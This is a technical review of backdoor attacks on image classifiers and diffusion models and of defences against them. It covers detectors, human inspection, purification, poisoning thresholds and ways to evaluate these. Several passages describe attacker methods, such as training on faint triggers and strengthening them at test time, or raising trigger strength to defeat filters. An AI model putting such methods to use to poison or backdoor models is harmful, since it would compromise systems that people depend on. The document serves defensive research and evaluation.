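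A purified copy is a poor substitute for the original image when the trigger survives. Without originals, the defender can still compare many images with the same label side by side and look for a repeated pattern. This might expose a fixed patch or overlay in a training set, but none of the four studies tested it.

### Inspecting a model's perturbed images

People can also examine the model before any triggered image arrives. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter alter images to make the classifier fail, then look for traces of a patch trigger in the altered images.

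Small changes that fool an ordinary classifier look like meaningless noise to a person. Sun and colleagues therefore make the classifier less sensitive to such changes by adding random noise to many copies of the input, denoising each copy, and taking the most common prediction. They then compute a large change that makes this smoothed classifier give a wrong answer. This change has to resemble something the classifier has learned, which is often the trigger if the classifier has a patch backdoor. Dense spots of colour appear in the altered images, mostly in the colours of the original patch.

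Fifteen people with a background in computer science judged whether classifiers were poisoned. They worked in three groups of five, and each group had a different aid.

| Aid | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Perturbed images from the smoothed classifier | 89% |
| Perturbed images from the original classifier | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean images | 52% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate if half of the classifiers were poisoned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. Unsurprisingly, these maps did not help, because the images were clean and had no trigger to highlight. With only five people in each group, each participant accounts for a fifth of the group's average.

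Participants cut suspicious patches out of the perturbed images and added them to other pictures. Patches from the smoothed classifier's images had an average attack success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers, compared with 6% on clean ones. Patches cut out at random reached only 8% on the poisoned classifiers. A reviewer who finds a strange spot of colour can therefore use this method to measure whether the model responds to it.

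The defender needs full access to the model and some test images, but not the trigger, the training data or a clean original. The main limitation, according to Sun and colleagues, is that the method does not apply directly to warps, overlays or reflections. A black-and-white patch was also harder to recognise in a classifier for pandas and aeroplanes, because pandas have the same colours. The method therefore works best for triggers that people can already see in an image, but the defender does not have to wait for an image that contains one.

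Saliency maps may be more useful on triggered images. Han and colleagues found that the map for a white square highlighted a corner outside the face. The maps of Wang and colleagues highlighted the red flower, which would strongly suggest that the flower mattered more than the dog. For the wider smile, however, the map highlighted the mouth, which a reviewer would expect a face detector to use. Nguyen and Tran report that the maps for their warp resembled those of a clean model. These papers do not measure whether the maps help viewers.

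### Similarity scores as stand-ins for viewers

User studies are slow, so researchers often report how similar a triggered image is to its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on M, the mean squared change in the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/M)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them, so a lower value means greater similarity.

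Three changes to a greyscale image 32 pixels wide show how the first two scores can be misleading. The SSIM values are for windows of 7 by 7 pixels.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten a uniform grey picture by 8/255 | 30.1 | 0.998 |
| Turn one pixel white in the middle of a black picture | 30.1 | 0.93 |
| Move the edge between a black half and a white half by half a pixel | 21.1 | 0.93 |

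A viewer without the original could hardly notice the brightening or the moved edge, but would probably see the white dot at once. The dot has the same PSNR as the brightening and a much higher PSNR than the moved edge. Its SSIM differs from that of the brightening but is the same as that of the moved edge.

The viewers' answers also suggest that a large measured change doesn't necessarily make a trigger easy to notice. A warp can change many pixels by a large amount, yet people missed 39% of the warped signs and only 9% of the signs with a patch. The added harness is stronger evidence. It replaces part of the photograph, so all three similarity scores should rate it as a large change, but it had the highest fooling rate of the six triggers in its study. The scores compare an image with its original, while a viewer who has never seen the original can judge only whether the image looks normal.

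None of the four studies reports similarity scores alongside its fooling rates, so readers cannot calculate from them how closely the two agree. The scores are probably more reliable for comparing weak and strong versions of one trigger. Nguyen and Tran, for example, use PSNR and LPIPS to compare warps of different strengths. LPIPS may also match human judgement better than PSNR does, but none of these studies tests that for triggers.

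All three scores also require the clean original. An attacker has it and can use the scores to adjust a trigger, but a defender who receives a single image cannot calculate them.

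## Weighing detectability against the attacker's need to succeed

An attacker can use similarity scores to make a trigger fainter, but the trigger still has to work. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that researchers underestimate defences when they study an attack's detectability and robustness separately. If an attack is robust but easy to detect, the defender will examine the model closely, retrain it or refuse to use it. The defender can remove a fragile backdoor without finding it, even if it is hard to detect.

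Their work is about detecting and repairing models, but the argument also applies to images. The same trigger must pass inspection, survive purification and still activate the backdoor, so the attack fails if the defender catches the trigger or if it no longer works.

### The share of attacks that get through

Suppose a service checks every submitted image, rejects the ones it flags and purifies the rest. The attacker's remaining success is then

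remaining success = (1 − detection rate) × ASR after purification

After purification with DataElixir, the latent trigger still had an ASR of 78.28% on the CIFAR-10 subset. At that rate, a detector must catch at least 87.2% of triggered images to hold the attacker's overall success to 10%, because it can miss at most 0.10/0.7828 = 12.8% of them. This is only an illustration, because Xiang and colleagues purified training images, and the rate for purified test images could be quite different.

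The next table applies the formula to rates from earlier sections. The rates for each trigger come from separate studies, so the results are rough.

| Trigger | ASR after purification | Who or what inspects | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Remaining success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 100% | DCT detector | 90.5% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | Retrained DCT detector | about 80% | about 15% | 15% |
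| Warp, traffic signs | 56.1% | DCT detector | 6.1% | 1.5% | 53% |
| Warp, traffic signs | 56.1% | Trained viewers | 61.4% | 17.4% | 22% |
| Latent trigger | 78.3% | Viewers guessing, 5% flagged | 5% | 5% | 74% |

The patch survived purification completely and still has the lowest remaining success, because the detector catches it so often.

The formula assumes that the images a detector misses are just as likely to keep a working trigger as the ones it catches. For example, purification might disable the trigger in 22 of 100 images, and the detector might catch 87 of the 100. No attack succeeds if the detector catches all 78 images with working triggers, but 13% succeed if it catches all 22 disabled ones, because the 13 images it misses then all have working triggers. Without that assumption, the detection rate has to be above 90% to guarantee that fewer than 10% of attacks succeed.

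A trigger that survives purification could plausibly evade a frequency detector too. Denoising and detection both work best on fine detail, so a trigger that leaves little of it in the image is more likely to get past both.

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. If the service blocks the attacker after the first flagged image, the chance of ever succeeding is about 10%, because each attempt is almost nine times as likely to be flagged as to succeed. But at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the service would also block half of honest users by their thirtieth image.

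Whether a detector is worth its false alarms depends on how much the purifier leaves for it to do. Let q be the share of submitted images that carry a trigger, D the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and A the ASR after purification. Adding the detector is worthwhile if one successful attack does more harm than

(1 − q) × F / (q × D × A)

false alarms. With one triggered image in 10,000, a detection rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 2.3% and an ASR of 78%, this comes to about 330 false alarms. If a better purifier cuts the ASR to 5%, it rises to about 5,100. A defender with a very good purifier may still want the detector, but mainly for the warning that the model has a backdoor.

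### Removing training images does not lower the ASR in proportion

The formula does not apply to a training set. If a detector removes 90% of the poisoned images, the network can still learn the trigger from the remaining 10%.

Zhou and colleagues measured this with Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in a network's internal features. It caught 80% of the CIFAR-10 images with a patch, but the final model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.0%. It caught 98% of the images with a faint overlay, leaving about 98 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the data set, and the ASR was still 57.4%.

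Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of poisoned images directly in *Checkerboard*. Their clean-label trigger slightly lightens and darkens alternate pixels in a very fine chessboard pattern. In the table, their smaller poisoned sets represent the images a detector might have missed. But a real detector would probably miss the least conspicuous images, which could also be the least effective.

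| Trigger and data set | Poisoned images | Share removed | Images left | ASR with the images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80% | 986 | 98.0% |
| Faint overlay, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 98% | 98 | 57.4% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 95% | 1 | 74.4% |
| Checkerboard, 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 12% | 460 | 59.2% |

The checkerboard's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 95.7% with all 20 poisoned images, and removing 95% of them would lower it by only about 21 percentage points. On the ImageNet classes, its ASR was 83.8% with all 520 poisoned images, and removing 12% of them would lower it by more than 24 percentage points.

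This is probably because extra examples add little once a network has learned the trigger well, whereas each image matters when the attack has close to the minimum it needs. Defenders do not know in advance which case they face. Clean-label attacks are often closer to the minimum. For example, when Spectral Signatures caught 85% of the images in a label-consistent attack, the final ASR was only 2.3%.

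A detection rate on training images is therefore not enough to judge a defence. Whoever tests the detector also has to train a new model on the remaining images and measure its ASR.

### What to do with the flagged images

Zeng and colleagues' original DCT detector caught 99.99% of watermarked CIFAR-10 images, with a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. In a training set of 50,000 images with 1% poisoned, it would flag about 500 poisoned images and 1,130 clean ones, so nearly 70% of the flagged images would be clean.

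The number of flags would not prove that anyone had poisoned the data. A clean set of the same size would produce about 1,150 flags at the same 2.3% false-positive rate. If the rate on this collection were 3.3%, a clean set would produce about 1,650, slightly more than the poisoned one. Moving the detector between data sets changed its false-positive rate by far more than one percentage point.

Assuming a human reviewer needs ten seconds per image, checking all 1,630 flagged images takes about four and a half hours. The reviewer could recognise a watermark, or a bird labelled "airplane". With the latent trigger and correct labels, a reviewer performing at chance level would be as likely to return a poisoned image to the training set as a clean one.

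Reviewing a small random sample of the flagged images takes much less work than reviewing them all, and may be enough to discover a visible trigger. If 500 of the 1,630 flagged images are poisoned, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one. If the attacker poisoned only 20 images, as in the checkerboard attack, and the detector caught them all, the reviewer would need to look at about 160 flagged images for a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding one helps because the defender can then search all the other images for the same pattern.

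Discarding every flagged image requires no reviewer but loses 2.3% of the clean data. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a loss of this size barely lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures flagged 2% to 4% of clean images in the patch and overlay tests, and accuracy afterwards was 92.3% to 92.7%, compared with about 93.2% after DataElixir. Accuracy was still 88% to 89% after activation clustering, another defence, which flagged almost half of the clean images.

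These averages could hide larger losses in particular classes. A frequency detector is more likely to flag clean images with a lot of fine detail, so a class of textured objects might lose many of its examples. Discarding flagged images is also harder after deployment. A phone can prompt its owner to take another photograph, but a car cannot ignore every road sign that its detector flags.

Purification keeps the flagged images but takes computing time. At the speeds Miah and Bi measured on CIFAR-10, purifying 1,630 images takes 46 minutes with ZIP and just under three hours with SampDetox. Purifying all 50,000 would take about a day with ZIP and three and a half days with SampDetox. Purifying only the flagged images saves most of that time, but every trigger the detector misses also escapes purification.

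Purifying an image doesn't correct a false label, so DataElixir assigns new labels. Zhou and colleagues report that on average 98.1% of the labels in the purified data were correct on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on Tiny ImageNet. A trigger that survives purification would go back into the training set, now in an image that the defender considers safe.

For a large training set, discarding flagged images is usually the best choice, with a small human review to find out what the detector caught. Purifying makes more sense when images are scarce, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiments with 100 original images per class, but the strongest evidence of a trigger surviving purification also comes from that setting.

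### Does stealth cost the attacker success?

Defenders are much better off if making a trigger harder to detect always makes it less effective. Han, Zhao and colleagues (*UIBDiffusion*, 2025) state that weakening a backdoor to hide it can make it far less effective, but claim to have avoided this problem.

The attack targets a diffusion model. When the random starting noise contains the trigger, the backdoored model generates a picture the attacker chose, such as a cat or a hat. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered noise samples that produce this picture, so it is not comparable with the rates for classifiers. Earlier attacks of this kind used conspicuous triggers such as a grey box or a pair of glasses.

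Han and colleagues instead used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier misjudge most images. An ordinary perturbation had an ASR of 43.75% as a trigger. Their optimised version reached 100% with a poison rate of 5%, while an earlier attack with a visible trigger reached 56% at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger's norm was 1.80, compared with 6.21 for the visible triggers. It also got past two defences that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model.

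These results suggest that a good search can find a trigger that is both fainter and more effective. But better optimisation alone explains the jump from 43.75% to 100% only if the two patterns were equally strong. Han and colleagues support their claim of invisibility with norms and example pictures. They neither asked viewers to find the trigger nor ran a frequency detector, so their claim of undetectability rests mainly on tests with the two defences that reconstruct triggers.

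The noise bound derived earlier gives another reason for caution. A diffusion model starts from noise with σ = 1, so if ordinary noise activated the backdoor 1% of the time, a trigger with a norm of 1.80 could activate it at most 30% of the time. If the model scales pixel values to the range −1 to 1, the norm doubles and the limit rises to 90%. A 100% activation rate would require either a trigger that is stronger during generation than its published norm suggests or a backdoor that ordinary noise activates more than 1% of the time.

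*LADDER* has evidence for both views. One of its experiments on CIFAR-10 optimised a trigger by gradient descent, which improves a pattern in small steps, and varied the weights given to effectiveness and to a small norm. With more weight on effectiveness, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew stronger. Over a narrow range of weights, the failure rate and the trigger's strength both changed abruptly, and repeated runs gave very different triggers.

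They then used an evolutionary search, which keeps many candidate triggers, recombines and alters them, and retains those that no other candidate beats on every goal. Most of the resulting triggers had the desired high ASR and norm below 0.4. The first search changed pixels and the second changed low frequencies, so the gain may come partly from the kind of trigger. The evolutionary search also still produces a set of compromises between the goals. A norm of 0.32 is small enough that noise with σ = 0.25 cuts the ASR to 15% or less, so the trade-off between stealth and success returns when the defender adds noise.

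The checkerboard shows the conflict in the mathematics of the attack itself. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a network learns a pattern most easily if it stands out from the natural variation between images. For a trigger δ, they therefore maximise

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ describes how the pixel values of natural images vary together. If the frequency coefficients vary independently, this is the same quantity as the detection score d² in the theory section. The attacker is choosing the trigger that a defender who knew the pattern could detect most easily.

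Their experiments partly support the link. With 20 poisoned images and the same maximum change per pixel, the fine checkerboard had an ASR of 95.7%, while one with 2-by-2-pixel blocks had 33.9%. Strong blurring reduced the fine version's ASR to almost zero on CIFAR-10. The coarser version kept an ASR of 51% to 71% after the same blurring, but only with 100 poisoned images. However, a colour pattern that maximised the same score for the measured statistics of CIFAR-10 reached an ASR of only 10.2%, so standing out is not enough to make a trigger easy to learn.

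Turner and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also train the model on a faint trigger and use a stronger one at test time. When Yang and colleagues trained on a checkerboard that changed each pixel by only 4/255, the same trigger had an attack success rate of 37.5% at test time. Raising the change to 10/255 at test time increased the rate to 95.9%, so the attack could use faint training images and still succeed almost every time.

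Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a similar trade-off, in which poisoning more images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their defences mitigated all the poisoning attacks they tested, using trusted images equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet and losing at most two points of accuracy. An attacker who controls the training can do better by also choosing where in the model's weights to store the backdoor.

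On this evidence, better optimisation can remove strength that a trigger does not need, but an attacker who weakens it further has to give something up. The noise bound limits how faint a trigger can be if it has to survive added noise, but there is no such limit on how natural it can look to a person. The added harness changed many pixels, yet viewers could not tell it from a real one, so an attacker may be able to fool a reviewer without weakening the trigger.

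### Testing survival and detection together

Published tests often use different triggers to measure survival and detection. FREAK, which analyses the frequencies a model responds to, caught 49% of CIFAR-10 images with the fine checkerboard, at a false-positive rate of 14%. The coarser checkerboard was the one that survived strong blurring. Its detection rate could be higher or lower, so these results do not show that one trigger can both survive blurring and evade detection.

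Xiang and colleagues come closer, testing both purification and human inspection on the same attack. But they did not test a frequency detector, and their viewers saw poisoned training images, whereas a deployed service would receive triggered test images.

A fair test would use the same triggered images at the same strength for both purification and detection. It would report the ASR before and after purification, the no-trigger level, and the accuracy on clean images. It would set the detector's false-positive rate in advance, perhaps at 1%, and measure it on clean images from the same source. The most useful figure is the share of triggered images that the detector misses and that still work after purification. Counting these images directly avoids assuming that detection and survival are independent. With 1,000 triggered images, a measured share of 10% has a standard error of about one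 percentage point.

Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detectability by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a clean one. The same measure works for images, but a detector can score well on it and still be of little practical use. The viewers who judged the warped signs had a d′ of 1.23. A detector with that d′ has an area of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but it catches only 14% of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

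The detection rate alone is also inadequate because it leaves out false positives. A detector called PoisonSpot flagged 5% of the images poisoned with the checkerboard trigger and 74% of the clean ones, so reversing its classifications would have made it more accurate.

Viewers should judge the same images, mixed with clean ones from the same source, and the report should give each viewer's detection and false-positive rates.

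The attacker in the test should know the defence and be free to respond to it. Yang and colleagues tried this with a filter that estimates how much of the checkerboard an image contains and subtracts it. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the ASR to 50.0%, but doubling the trigger's strength raised it to 89.2%. Taken alone, the second figure suggests that the attacker can overcome the filter.

A detector could change that conclusion. FREAK's rates on the original trigger correspond to a d′ of 1.06. If doubling the trigger's strength also doubled d′, which nobody has measured, FREAK would catch 85% of triggered images instead of 49% at the same false-positive rate.

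| Trigger strength | ASR after filtering | Detection rate | Remaining success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 49% | 25% |
| Doubled | 89.2% | 85% (assumed) | 13% |

The stronger trigger would survive the filter more often but succeed about half as often overall. An attacker who knew about both defences would keep the original strength or look for a strength between the two. A fair test should therefore let the attacker choose the strength that gives the highest success rate after both defences, and report that rate.

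### What would count as evidence from the field

In the experiments described here, researchers planted the triggers and knew which images contained them. The results show how often a detector or a viewer catches such triggers, but not how often real data sets contain them or whether either kind of inspection has stopped a real attack.

A flagged image from a real collection would be weak evidence of an attack by itself. The defender would also need to show that a model trained on the collection responds to the pattern when someone adds it to other images. Even then, the pattern may be accidental. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can change a model's prediction although nobody planted that trigger, so proof of an attack would need some record of who altered the images. Successful attacks are less likely to leave such records because the defender may never notice them.

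Inspection is hardest in the largest data sets, where field evidence would matter most. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a demonstration that 400 poisoned image-label pairs among 400 million are enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images with text. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2.3% would flag about 9.2 million clean images in a data set that size. Even if it also caught all 400 poisoned images, only one flagged image in 23,000 would contain the trigger. At ten seconds per image, a single reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to check them.
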